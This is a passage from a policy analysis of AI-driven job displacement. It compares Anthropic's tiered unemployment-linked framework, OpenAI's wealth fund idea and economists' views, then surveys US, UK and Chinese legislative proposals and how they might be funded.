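Anthropic (2026) recommends wage insurance, among other measures, in its *Economic Policy Framework*. American workers around 50 did well under it, but Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Brookings instead uses Denmark as a model, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily, benefits are generous, and the state helps people find work. That combination addresses Cochrane's complaint that European job protection makes firms afraid to hire.

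Many countries have no such system to improve. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures cited by Anthropic. For the rest, building response capacity would mean starting with ways to identify and pay people.

### What AI companies propose

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, ties policies to the unemployment rate. Some would start now regardless of the rate: better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment benefits. The rest fall into three tiers.

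- At about 5% unemployment, the government would offer wage insurance and training grants, reward firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them, and give more Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies.
- At about 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, and people who had used them up or could not find a first job would get monthly payments. If disruption went beyond what the economy could absorb, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement".
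- Above any previous peak, the government might need a basic income or new taxes, possibly on tokens or computing power. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for this case.

Anthropic's proposal is close to McAfee's, with response capacity first and most of the steering later. Unlike McAfee's, it sets a threshold for starting the second stage, 10% unemployment. That may be too late. Anthropic bases its case for managing the pace on the work of Korinek and Stiglitz, in whose model steering eventually becomes less useful. By the time unemployment had more than doubled, firms would have closed training programmes and reorganised around AI. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share, and changes in these could start the second stage sooner.

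Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in postponing restrictions. But it asks for mandatory reporting by AI companies, including itself, and says any limits on displacement should apply equally to every firm. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* that the company also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The headline overstates the proposal, since Anthropic lists such taxes only as possibilities to study.

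In a white paper, OpenAI described a public wealth fund that would give ordinary people a stake in AI companies, though Brookings notes that the paper did not endorse specific proposals. Such a fund would share the profits of AI without changing AI's effect on jobs.

The statement's organisers asked for incentives and institutions without specifying any, and Korinek's later work at Anthropic doesn't specify any either. The model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers choose assumptions about AI and see the resulting growth and unemployment. Anthropic says the model "leaves out policy responses" (Fortune, 2026), so it can show how bad a scenario might be but not whether a tax or a benefit would improve it.

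### Two kinds of guardrail

The statement calls for "guardrails" to help steer AI towards complementing people. In Washington, the word often means rules to stop AI from helping with cyberattacks or weapons, or from escaping human control. A model that passes every test for those dangers could still replace thousands of accountants.

Sen. Mark Warner's July package includes one bill that would pay for retraining and another that would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before release, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Anthropic covers these two subjects in separate policy frameworks. Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for model testing the day after the statement's release. Guggenheim reports that the body's tests would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for releasing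 a model in the United States.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three more proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Those limits would also slow AI's effects on jobs, but they wouldn't favour AI that complements workers.

Recent announcements in Britain and China are also mostly about safety. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in November that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards the same month, ifeng reported. Adopting all of these proposals would do almost nothing about job displacement.

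### What both sides could accept

Acemoglu and McAfee both want more research, so neither has much reason to oppose linked records of AI use and hiring. Both would probably also accept repairs to unemployment insurance, which help people without the government telling companies what to build. Cochrane would probably object to the cost of larger benefits, and he sees no need for more research.

About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. Anthropic proposes payments to states that recognise each other's licences and shorten the route to qualifying, which would make it easier for displaced office workers to move into fields such as health care. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would go further by giving nurses a wider role, which doctors' organisations would probably resist.

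Funding is harder to agree on. Casar, Warner and Wyden would all pay for help for workers with taxes on AI or data centres, so anyone who wants their plans for response capacity has to accept a tax that makes AI more expensive. General revenue could fund this help without such a tax, but Anthropic warns that large deficits may leave the government little room to do so.

The taxes might also raise too little. Supporting 850,000 displaced workers a year would cost around $43 billion, by the estimate given earlier. At Casar's starting rate of 3%, AI companies would need taxable sales of more than $1.4 trillion a year to cover it. A moratorium on building data centres would make the problem worse, because Wyden's tax would fall mainly on new ones.

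Limited time also forces a choice, mostly within the agencies that would carry out the laws. State unemployment offices can't easily replace their old computers, apply new national standards and start a jobseeker's allowance all at once. Adding the new benefits first risks repeating the delays of 2020, while replacing the computers first means that people who lose work in the meantime get the old benefits.

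Political attention has gone mainly to data centres. The only bill described here that has passed either chamber would make large data centres pay for their power and the grid upgrades they need. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored it. The bill might cost data centres an extra $35 billion over ten years, but it would not help people who lose their jobs.

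Republicans and Democrats in Congress have together sponsored bills on layoff reports, statistics and a commission, while the proposals for AI taxes and larger unemployment benefits come from Democrats and their independent ally Sanders. So far, the parties have disagreed more about taxing and spending than about whether to steer AI or prepare to respond to it. In 2027, Congress could therefore most easily pass the response measures that would help it notice a shock. Measures that would pay people still need votes from legislators whom neither McAfee's argument nor Acemoglu's has yet persuaded.
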